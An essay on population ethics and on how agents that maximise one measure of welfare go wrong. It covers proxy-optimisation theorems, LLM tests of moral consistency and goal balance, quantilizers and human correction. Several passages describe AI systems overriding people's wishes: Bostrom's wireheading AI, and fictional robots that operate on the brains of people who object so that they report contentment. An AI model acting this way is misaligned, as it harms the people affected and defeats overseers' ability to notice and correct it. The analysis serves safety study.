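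If humans kept one galaxy out of a hundred billion, the total pleasure in the universe would fall by at most about one part in a hundred billion. A strict classical utilitarian would still have to object, but almost any doubt about the theory would justify the loss. A probability of more than one in a hundred billion that losing humanity is as bad as losing all the pleasure in the universe would be enough. In a later paper, Carl Shulman and Bostrom recommend preserving humanity partly as a hedge against moral error.

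The same compromise would be harder to reach with an agent that only minimised suffering. A classical utilitarian would give up only a tiny fraction of the possible happiness, but if the rest of the universe contained no suffering, the human galaxy would contain all the remaining suffering. The suffering-minimising agent would have a reason to agree only if it doubted its own aim or could make the people there safe from suffering without killing them.

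## How people and language models weigh harm against benefit

Many arguments about suffering and happiness rely on intuition. Ord expects his readers to accept a small pain for a larger pleasure, and Narveson's slogan about making happy people persuades mostly because it sounds right. Psychologists have begun to test how widely people share these intuitions.

### How much happiness makes up for suffering

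*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants, mostly Americans. In the first, 474 people imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants. Some inhabitants always felt as if they were falling in love, and the rest as if they were being tortured. Participants said what share would have to be happy for it to be better for the world to exist than not. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. Other participants considered lives that mixed the two feelings, and required happiness 75% of the time.

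This looks like an exchange rate of three, but people may think that torture is more intense than love is pleasant. A later experiment with 278 people ruled out that explanation by using mild feelings of equal intensity. Participants accepted that anyone who had an hour of each would consider the two hours neutral overall. They still wanted 62% of people to be happy, or each person to be happy 60% of the time, an exchange rate of about 1.5. Those who wanted each person to be happy more than half the time were overruling that person's own judgement, which is what Ord objects to in the weighted formula.

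Participants disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, much as a classical utilitarian would.

Another experiment, with 356 people, varied the intensity on a scale from −100 to +100. The last column of the table shows what a classical utilitarian would require if "mild" means 1 and "extreme" means 100.

| Happiness and suffering in the world | Average share of happy people required | Classical utilitarian's answer |
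|---|---|---|
| Both extreme | 72% | just over 50% |
| Both mild | 65% | just over 50% |
| Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 62% | about 1% |
| Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82% | just over 99% |

No single exchange rate between happiness and suffering fits these answers. In the third row, participants implicitly gave a unit of suffering about 160 times as much weight as a unit of happiness. In the fourth, they gave a unit of suffering about a twentieth as much weight as a unit of happiness, and so approved of a world that a classical utilitarian would consider terrible. People do respond to intensity, as Caviola and colleagues conclude, but far less than the scale requires. Many participants may have started from the idea that most people should be happy and then adjusted the figure a little. The first two rows suggest that people give suffering more weight as it becomes more extreme,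 though this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

How much happiness people require to outweigh suffering also depends on whether they are judging a world or deciding whether to create it. In preliminary studies, participants required more happiness when asked whether they would push a button to create the world. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that, in this case, they required an average of roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one.

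An older pilot study by the psychologists Rozin and Royzman found even stronger refusals. They asked 14 people whether they would press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would press it, and 13 said that no number of beneficiaries would be enough. These refusals are weak evidence for the threshold view, which is about how good outcomes are, because the sample is tiny and pressing the button means hurting someone. A participant who believed in a side constraint against harming people would refuse even if they thought the resulting world would be better.

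### Whether adding people is good

In two further experiments, participants rated the effect of adding one person to a world, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. In the first, 157 people considered a world of a million inhabitants, all at the zero level. Adding someone at +100 got an average rating of 5.06, and adding someone at −100 got 3.08. These ratings are 1.06 and 0.92 points from the midpoint, and the difference between those distances was not significant.

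In the second experiment, 369 people considered either an empty world or one with ten billion inhabitants. Ratings were more extreme for the empty world (5.64 for a happy person and 2.38 for an unhappy one) than for the full one (4.74 and 3.14), but they were symmetrical in both. Fewer than 2% of participants said they couldn't answer or that the question made no sense.

These results count against the claim that the procreation asymmetry is common sense, at least as a claim about value. The economist Spears reached a similar result by asking about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of his participants thought the child's possible happiness and suffering were both relevant, and only 15% thought suffering alone was. But people could still believe that creating a miserable child is forbidden while creating a happy one is optional. Caviola and colleagues did not test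 that belief, which is closer to what Frick defends.

People's enthusiasm for happy lives also fades as the numbers grow. In another experiment, 789 people rated their preference between civilisations that differed only in size, from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger).

| Inhabitants | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
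| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but they preferred one billion to ten billion. Their preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger as the numbers rose. Caviola and colleagues call this asymmetric scope sensitivity. The neutral ratings in the middle row suggest that part of the pattern is a dislike of very large populations, whatever their welfare. Relative to those ratings, the preference for more happy people falls from 0.47 to 0.23 as the numbers grow, and the preference for fewer unhappy people falls from 1.61 to 1.16. Unhappiness still matters several times as much as happiness at every size, but participants do not become more sensitive to it in larger populations.

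In one experiment, 482 people compared pairs of populations. One group compared a thousand people, each with a welfare of −100, with the same thousand plus another thousand at −90. On average they thought the second population was better, although it contains nearly twice as much suffering. An agent that maximised average welfare would agree, since the average rises from −100 to −95. Yet when asked a general question, the same participants said it was bad to add unhappy people who are slightly less unhappy than the rest. Across the whole experiment, instructions to think carefully made participants favour higher average welfare less, but did not reverse their preference for the larger unhappy population.

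Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge a population by answering an easier question about a single life with the same mixture of experiences. This would explain why participants required almost the same share of happiness in a population as in a lifetime. Reinstein, who summarised two expert reviews of the research, calls it a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about what people in general believe.

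### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

An agent that maximises total welfare must harm some people whenever this helps others enough, and it must care about strangers as much as about itself and its family. Most people resist both requirements. For years, psychologists measured "utilitarian" thinking mainly with dilemmas about killing one person to save several, which test only the first requirement. Oddly, people with psychopathic traits gave more utilitarian answers to these dilemmas.

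Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* to measure the two separately. They began with 94 statements, had 11 moral philosophers review them, and tested the remaining 77 on 960 people. The final scale has nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

Five of the statements measure "impartial beneficence", or equal concern for everyone's good. Two of these are that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one, and that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could do a great deal of good elsewhere. The other four measure "instrumental harm", the willingness to harm some people for the greater good. One of these is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds.

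The two scores were almost unrelated. Their correlation was 0.04 among the 960 people and 0.14 in a second sample of 282, and even the higher figure means that one score accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other. People who scored high on impartial beneficence tended to have more empathic concern and to be more religious, while those who scored high on instrumental harm tended to have less empathic concern and more psychopathic traits.

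Among 81 academics and graduate students in moral philosophy, the correlation was 0.75. Philosophers who accept utilitarianism know that it requires both attitudes, and those who reject it often reject both. Other people can combine great concern for strangers with a firm refusal to harm anyone, as Ross's duties of beneficence and non-maleficence allow.

The scale doesn't measure how much happiness someone thinks it takes to make up for suffering, so a classical and a negative utilitarian could get the same score. One of its statements on impartial beneficence is that failing to help is just as wrong as actively harming. Someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing will reject this statement, however much they care about strangers.

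### Testing language models

Researchers have also given the scale to language models. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) adapts it to reduce known biases in how models answer, and expands it tenfold. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) uses the original scale, along with moral dilemmas, to study models working in groups. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses 90 statements from the benchmark to measure how similar two models' moral ratings are. Two models answering at random would score about 49.5% on this measure, so a score near 50% is not evidence of shared values.

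A model's score on such a test means little unless the model gives much the same answer when the question is reworded. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) examined this consistency with two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that sends it towards one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path.

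In March 2026 he put several versions of each dilemma to four OpenAI models, 100 times per version. Two of the models, o3-mini and o3, reason at length before they answer. The original version only named the dilemma and asked, for example, "Should I pull the lever?" Another described the situation in full, and a third asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of answers in favour of sacrificing one person to save five.

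| Model | Trolley, named | Trolley, described | Trolley, "permissible" | Footbridge, named | Footbridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 |

Wording made a large difference in some cases. GPT-4o said yes to pulling the lever in the trolley problem 14% of the time when the prompt did not describe the problem, and 100% of the time when it did. The first figure was low mainly because the model refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of its replies. Nine days earlier, the same version of GPT-4o had said yes to the first prompt 30% of the time. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters in between.

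Some of the variation may be reasonable. When the prompt described the footbridge, GPT-4o-mini never answered that one should push the person, but it answered 92% of the time that pushing was permissible. Someone could consistently hold both opinions, because an act can be permissible without being something one should do. But the model also answered yes to a version of the trolley problem in which yes and no had swapped meanings, so it may just tend to answer yes.

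An earlier study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl used a single wording and suggested that models become more utilitarian as they reason better. Himmelreich finds no such trend in the trolley problem, where all four models favour pulling the lever once the prompt describes it. In the footbridge dilemma, the reasoning models accept the sacrifice more often, but only under some wordings. The models he tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may answer more consistently. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) applies a similar test to other moral conflicts, such as fairness against efficiency in funding libraries, by keeping the scenario fixed and changing the rest of the prompt.

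Both of Himmelreich's dilemmas concern instrumental harm. A model that recommends pulling the lever may or may not recommend giving money to distant strangers, just as people's scores on one half of the Oxford scale don't predict their scores on the other. Himmelreich worries more that if models recommend the sacrifice by default, many users may defer to an answer that ignores the details of their case.

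### Intuitions as evidence

In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene ask whether a conflict between utilitarianism and people's intuitions is a problem for the theory or for the intuitions.

Those who treat intuitions as evidence can point out that ethics has little else to start from. Gustafsson's century of torture, the man trapped in the transmitter room and the Repugnant Conclusion count against a theory only because people find the theory's implications unacceptable. A reaction that many people share is less likely to be one philosopher's quirk. Surveys can also correct philosophers who mistake their own reactions for everyone's, as some seem to have done with the procreation asymmetry.

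Sceptics reply that some intuitions come from habits of mind that have nothing to do with value. One is scope insensitivity, the tendency to ignore the size of a problem. In a 1992 study, people were willing to pay about the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Another is negativity bias, the tendency of bad events to affect people more than good ones. Caviola and colleagues suggest that this bias evolved because failing to avoid a danger could kill our ancestors, whereas missing an equally intense pleasure rarely did them as much harm.

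Scope insensitivity is a good reason to distrust reactions to cases with very large numbers, such as trillions of barely good lives or a television audience of a billion. The judgement that a minute of agony is worse than a minute of delight is good isn't open to this objection, because it involves no large numbers.

Negativity bias does threaten that judgement. But if evolution made danger more urgent than opportunity, it may also have made the worst pain more intense than the best pleasure. People who give extreme suffering more weight would then be partly right about how it feels, and a classical utilitarian could agree with them. The evolutionary explanation casts more doubt on the extra weight that participants gave to suffering that was only as intense as the happiness. Even there, it shows only that people might have the intuition whether or not it is true.

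Discounting every intuition would also leave classical utilitarians with little support for their view, since the claim that equal amounts of happiness and suffering matter equally is an intuition too. A fairer test is whether people keep an intuition once they see what it implies. The preference for adding people at −90 does badly on this test, because the participants who had it also rejected the general idea behind it. The extra weight people give to suffering over happiness of equal intensity has not failed in this way, but the experiment that found it was not a hard test, because it did not present participants with Ord's case of a trade that benefits everyone.

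Language models add little to this evidence because they learn from human writing and from their developers' further training. A model's agreement with a common human answer is therefore not independent evidence that the answer is true.

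## What goes wrong when an agent maximises one measure of welfare

An agent that maximises a single measure of welfare can fail in two ways. The measure may leave out something that matters, so that the score goes up while people's lives get worse. Even if the measure is correct, the agent may risk everything people have for a chance of a higher score. A remedy for one failure may do nothing about the other.

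### Measures that leave something out

Nobody can observe welfare directly, so an agent has to pursue a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the risk of doing this. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways in which this happens. Suppose a hospital tries to reduce suffering by minimising the pain scores that patients write on a form:

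- It tests many drugs and adopts the one with the lowest scores, which probably did well partly by luck.
- Mild sedation eases pain, but the very lowest scores come from patients too drowsy to feel or enjoy anything.
- New wording on the form lowers the scores without changing anyone's pain.
- Staff whose pay depends on the scores persuade patients to write lower ones.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when pursuing an incomplete proxy does more harm than good. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Lowering one attribute frees limited resources to raise another. The agent's proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to raise the proxy's value.

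An invented example has two attributes, comfort and freedom, both in units of welfare. The agent measures only comfort. Comfort starts at 0 and freedom at 10. Raising comfort to x allows at most 10 − x²/10 units of freedom.

| Comfort | Freedom | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 15 | −12.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |

The agent's score rises with every row. Total welfare also rises at first, because the first units of comfort reduce freedom only a little. Beyond 5 units of comfort, each additional unit takes away more than one unit of freedom. If freedom can fall no lower than −30, the agent stops there, and people are worse off than they would be if both comfort and freedom were zero.

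Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its measure is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the state would not be final, because the agent could lower that attribute slightly and use the resources to raise something it measures, which would increase its score.

Their main theorem is that an agent with an incomplete proxy will eventually reduce welfare to any given level or lower, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem applies when changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or makes the world worse. This is true, for instance, if people gain less and less from each attribute, relative to the resources it takes, as they get more of it. In the example, if freedom could fall to −80 instead of −30, the agent would push comfort up to 30 and total welfare down to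 −50.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, variety and community well-being, but the last two are hard to measure. When the system optimises revenue and engagement, overall value rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens with any other pair of the four.

The model assumes that every attribute competes with the others for resources, which is not always true. Health and friendship often support each other, so an agent that measured only health might have little reason to damage friendships, at least until it found that isolating people prevented infections. The theorem is most worrying for a very powerful agent, which can keep optimising after the easy improvements run out. A weak agent might never get beyond 5 units of comfort, and its designers would see only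 progress. In experiments that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists among studies of proxies, Gao and colleagues (2022) found a similar rise and fall when they optimised language models increasingly strongly for a learned measure of quality.

### Smiles and folded hands

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a powerful AI that fulfils its goals literally. If its goal is to make people smile, it paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If its designers forbid it to interfere with the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

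The grins show that smiling is a poor measure of happiness. The electrodes are a different case, because the people who have them may really feel intense pleasure. Anyone who thinks that pleasure is the only good has to count both the electrodes and turning all matter into pleasure as successes. Others will say that welfare includes more than happiness, such as friendship, achievement or contact with reality. Whether a measure is incomplete therefore depends partly on what welfare is, and philosophers disagree about that too.

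Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) shows how protecting people from harm can go wrong. Sledge, an inventor whose discovery led to a war that destroyed his planet, builds robots "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They spread from world to world and offer their services free. In the town of Two Rivers, they replace the police and the bank tellers, then forbid anything that might be dangerous. They operate on the brains of people who resist, to make them happy under the robots' care. Sledge tries to destroy the robots and fails. After they operate on him, he remembers nothing of his past and says he is happy. Underhill, a salesman who had tried to help him, sits with folded hands because there is nothing left to do.

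The robots prevent a great deal of suffering, and an agent that minimised N would have little objection to them. Most readers are horrified because the robots give no weight to people's wish to run their own lives. Williamson later linked the story's emotional force to his early childhood on an isolated ranch in Mexico, where his mother was so afraid of the surroundings that she kept him in a crib for too long. Parents can make the same mistake as the robots, although their children usually grow up and leave.

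The table of comfort and freedom leaves out another problem in the story. The robots alter the brains of the people who complain most strongly, so an agent that judged its work by asking people afterwards would hear that they were content.

### Language models with two goals

These agents pursue a single goal, but *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models that were supposed to look after two quantities would drift into maximising one. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in simple text simulations. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps per task. At every step, the model saw the full history and a separate score for each goal, then replied with a number for each goal.

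Both models mostly kept a single quantity near its target despite random changes. When they had to manage two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, they sometimes pushed one far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini began sensibly but then added larger and larger amounts to the second quantity, which ended 10,978 units above its target. The first quantity stayed close to its target almost throughout.

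In another task, the models divided up to 10 units a step between two stores. Each additional unit in a store was worth less than the one before, and the models lost points if the stores became unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, but from the eleventh step it put everything into the first store. The stores ended at 1,076 and 154. In the last step, the model earned less than 1 point for the units it added and lost 460 for the imbalance. A hint in the instructions about the need to balance the stores reduced such failures but did not eliminate them.

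Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the failures resemble those of a runaway maximiser. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that the models copy the pattern of their own recent answers. Copying fits some runs at least as well. After adding 310, 315 and 320 units, GPT-4o mini added 325, as it would if it were continuing the sequence, whatever its goal. In a task about harvesting a renewable resource, it took too little and repeated a cycle of 2, 3 and 4 units, which a maximiser would not do.

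Pihlakas and Kuriakose present selected runs and give no overall rates, so their study does not establish how common the failures are. Some runs went well throughout. Far more capable models are now in use, and they may do better. But the experiment shows that a system can understand two goals, pursue both competently for dozens of steps and then neglect one, so a short test could miss the problem.

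### Double or nothing

An agent can also destroy everything while maximising a perfect measure of welfare. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), the economist Tyler Cowen interviews the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian. He also felt "very strongly" that such a person should be neutral about risks to social welfare, judging a gamble only by its average result.

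Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

If one Earth is worth 1, the expected value after one round is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After n rounds, the expected value is 1.02ⁿ and the chance that anything is left is 0.51ⁿ.

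| Rounds | Earths if every round succeeds | Expected value | Chance that anything is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.22 | 0.12% |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 7.24 | about 6 in 10³⁰ |

An agent that maximises expected value accepts every round of the gamble, because each one raises the average outcome by 2%. After many rounds, the average is high only because a tiny chance of an enormous success outweighs the near certainty of losing everything. If the agent never stops, the chance that anything survives shrinks towards zero.

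Bankman-Fried first asked whether the two Earths would really be independent, since people from one might have settled the other anyway. Cowen told him to assume that there really would be two Earths. Bankman-Fried then wondered how anyone could know that the game was as described, but set that doubt aside. Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence. He compared it to the St Petersburg paradox, a puzzle in which a coin-tossing game has an infinite expected payoff, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play it. Bankman-Fried replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

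Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed in November 2022. A commentary in Fortune (2022) took his answer to a hypothetical question about a gamble to mean that he would keep playing, and said that most people would refuse even one round. That one answer is weak evidence that his philosophy caused the collapse. A jury later convicted him of fraud, and someone can be neutral about risk without deceiving anyone.

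Several views covered earlier reject Cowen's game because the odds are so nearly even. The first round is not worth playing if new people's happiness counts for less than about 96% as much as existing people's. A penalty on caused harm also rules it out if λ is above about 0.04. An agent that only minimises suffering would refuse as well, because the game raises expected suffering by 2%, but it would accept if the odds were reversed.

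If the chance of doubling were 90%, λ would have to be much larger, above 8, to rule out the first round. An agent that accepted ten rounds would have only about a 35% chance of keeping anything, although the expected value would be about 357 Earths. Many people would still refuse to stake humanity's survival on this game, so they object to more than the low odds in the 51% version.

### Maximising while unsure what is good

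Outside thought experiments, agents seldom know the odds or the right measure. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed the problem of not knowing the right measure in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022). Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to help others. Michael Nielsen points out that common definitions of it are about doing as much good as possible, although many members favour backing away from that aim.

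Karnofsky argued in an essay that maximising anything means being ready to sacrifice everything else for it, which is a terrible idea unless one is very sure it is the right thing to maximise. Effective altruists are not sure, because they disagree about what the good is and have no reliable way to measure it. He thought that most of them avoided the danger in practice by being moderate and respecting ordinary moral rules. After FTX collapsed, he wrote that he would make that part of the essay less reassuring.

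His warning is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, but it also applies to people, who have limited power and can change their minds. *Managing risks while trying to do good* describes a further problem that people have. Even sincere altruists want status, and others often reward them for trying to do good before the consequences are known, so someone who believes they are maximising welfare may be acting partly to win admiration.

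Karnofsky's argument doesn't show that people should do less good. A donor can give more to a well-tested treatment without sacrificing anything else important. The danger grows when an agent breaks promises, ignores objections or takes irreversible risks because it estimates that the gain in welfare is large enough.

### Choosing at random from the better options

One remedy is for the agent to stop seeking the highest score. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) introduces Jessica Taylor's proposal for "quantilizers", agents that pursue a measure less aggressively. Taylor was responding to cases such as an AI that tries to make money on the stock market and has no goal of avoiding a crash.

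A quantiliser starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each act under some ordinary way of behaving, such as how a person might act. It ranks the acts by the measure and picks one at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 10%.

This limits the damage from costs that the measure leaves out. Let D(a) be the probability of act a in the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser, and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q can raise the probability of an act by at most a factor of 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. It follows that

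Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

With q at 10%, the expected hidden cost is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour.

Suppose ordinary behaviour is equally likely to produce any of a thousand plans, which score from 1 to 1,000. Only the plan that scores 1,000 causes a disaster, which does 10,000 points of harm that the score leaves out. A maximiser always chooses that plan, while an agent that picks at random from the top tenth chooses it once in a hundred times. The second agent's average score is 950.5 and its expected harm from the disaster is 100, for a net result of about 850, compared with about 490 for ordinary behaviour.

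The agent gives up any good that depends on finding a rare plan. If only one plan in a million would cure a disease, an agent that picks from the top tenth will almost certainly miss it. A smaller q makes the cure more likely, but also weakens the protection. If the disaster did a million units of harm instead of 10,000, picking from the top tenth would already be much worse than ordinary behaviour.

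An agent that made the choice in the example a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. It is also unclear which base distribution to use for an AI that can do things no person could.

*When to use quantilization* explains why ordinary behaviour might be a reasonable starting point. People may forget to include some failures in a measure, but they should not leave out mistakes they often make. If the measure omits only harms, quantilisers offer the best guarantee available. That assumption suits a limited task better than an attempt to improve the world, where even ordinary acts can have vast unforeseen effects.

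### Limits and diminishing returns

Designers could also change the objective so that more is not always better. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature within a narrow range. An agent with such a target scores lower if it overshoots, so it has no quantity to increase without limit. They think this also weakens the case for feeding a utility monster.

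For goods without a natural target, Pihlakas and Kuriakose recommend diminishing returns. Under a plain sum, an agent has no reason to balance two goods. The run that ended with 1,076 and 154 units had the same total, 1,230, as an even split of 615 each. On the logarithmic scale that the simulation used, an even split would have earned about 337 points over the run, while the uneven one earned about 254 before the penalty for imbalance. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training language models with such scales might make the models better at balancing goals.

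Diminishing returns help only with the goods an agent measures. An agent that measures only comfort will still drive freedom to its minimum, because any extra comfort raises the score, even if only slightly. If the score were capped so that comfort above 5 units added nothing, the agent would have no reason to go past the best row of the table. But the designers would have to know where to set the cap, because a cap of 20 would permit the worst row.

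Like satisficing, a cap can waste real benefits, and it doesn't rule out extreme measures. Bostrom discusses an AI that only has to make a fixed number of paperclips. It can never be quite certain that it has made enough, so it may keep using resources to check.

In the double-or-nothing game, a high limit on how many Earths an agent values barely helps. An agent that valued each Earth equally up to 1,000, and valued no more beyond that, would play nine rounds before refusing, and would have only a 0.23% chance of having anything left. An agent that valued outcomes by the logarithm of the number of Earths would refuse the first round, because losing everything would be infinitely bad.

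That agent's caution depends on how many other inhabited planets there are. If there were 99 others like Earth that the game couldn't affect, losing Earth would reduce the total by only 1%, and the same agent would accept the first round. Its decision about Earth would then depend on people whom the decision can't affect, which is what Parfit objected to in his example of research in Egyptology.

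### Correction by people

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. One is to stop the agent from changing anything that it does not measure. Any increase in its score is then a real improvement, because everything else stays the same. But the agent has to avoid affecting things that its designers were unable to list, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult. It also has to pass up worthwhile trade-offs. In the table, it could not raise comfort at all, because that would reduce freedom, even though gaining 5 units of comfort is worth losing 2.5 units of freedom.

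The other remedy is to let people change the proxy, or switch the agent off, at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the agent might destroy a huge amount of something unmeasured for a tiny gain in its score. In that worst case, people can do no better than to switch it off immediately.

People have better prospects if the agent never wastes resources, and so lowers one attribute only to raise another. They can then tell it to pursue the attributes that currently benefit them most per unit of resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small enough changes will make people better off. In the example, people would first tell the agent to increase comfort, then tell it to stop at 5 units, where the benefit of a little more comfort would equal the harm from the freedom lost.

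They also show that combining the two remedies can lead to the best possible state. At each stage, the agent trades between the attribute people would gain most from and the one they would gain least from, and leaves everything else unchanged. However, people would have to know how much every attribute mattered to them at each stage.

Under human correction, an agent that can improve the world in a day has to wait while people examine the results, and those who are suffering have to wait too. The method also works only if people notice what they have lost and the agent lets them respond. Sledge noticed, but his robots altered his mind before he could stop them.

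### Uncertainty about the objective

An agent that doubted its own measure might need less correction. Suppose it thinks there is a probability p that only comfort matters and a probability 1 − p that comfort and freedom matter equally. The expected value of x units of comfort is then

x + (1 − p)(10 − x²/10),

which is highest when x = 5/(1 − p). An agent that is certain that both matter stops at 5. If it thinks the two possibilities equally likely, it stops at 10. If it is at least 75% confident that only comfort matters, it goes all the way to 20, the highest level available when freedom can't fall below −30.

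Doubt makes the agent more moderate without anyone setting a cap. It also gives the agent a reason to listen when people object, since their objections are evidence about what matters. But the agent will sometimes hold back when its measure was right. If only comfort mattered, the agent that stopped at 10 would have achieved half of what it could. Doubt also protects less as the agent becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified. Another way to build in doubt is to leave some outcomes unranked, as Eckersley proposes.

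### Whether a correct maximiser would avoid the problem

Defenders of maximising can reply that these failures come from doing it badly. An agent that really maximised expected value would account for the chance that its measure was wrong, the value of asking for advice and the harm irreversible mistakes could do. It would pick at random or accept correction if that led to better results. On this view, Karnofsky's warning is advice about how to maximise well.

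A competent maximiser would expect some of these problems and correct for them. For example, an agent that compares a thousand equally good projects using rough estimates, and picks the one with the highest estimate, will probably overrate that project by about three times the typical error in its estimates. A competent maximiser would mark the estimate down to allow for this.

But the agent can allow only for errors that it can represent. In the calculation about comfort and freedom, it could not have assigned freedom a probability if nobody had thought of freedom. It might keep some general doubt about whether its list was complete, but it would not know which other goods to protect. An agent that mistakenly put the probability that freedom matters at 1% would also calculate correctly and still push comfort to 20.

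The reply doesn't help with double or nothing. Cowen and Bankman-Fried assumed that the odds were known and that a second Earth would double the value, so there is no error to allow for. An agent that accepts those terms and maximises expected value has to keep playing. It can refuse only by valuing a second Earth less than the first, or by no longer judging risks solely by their average outcome.
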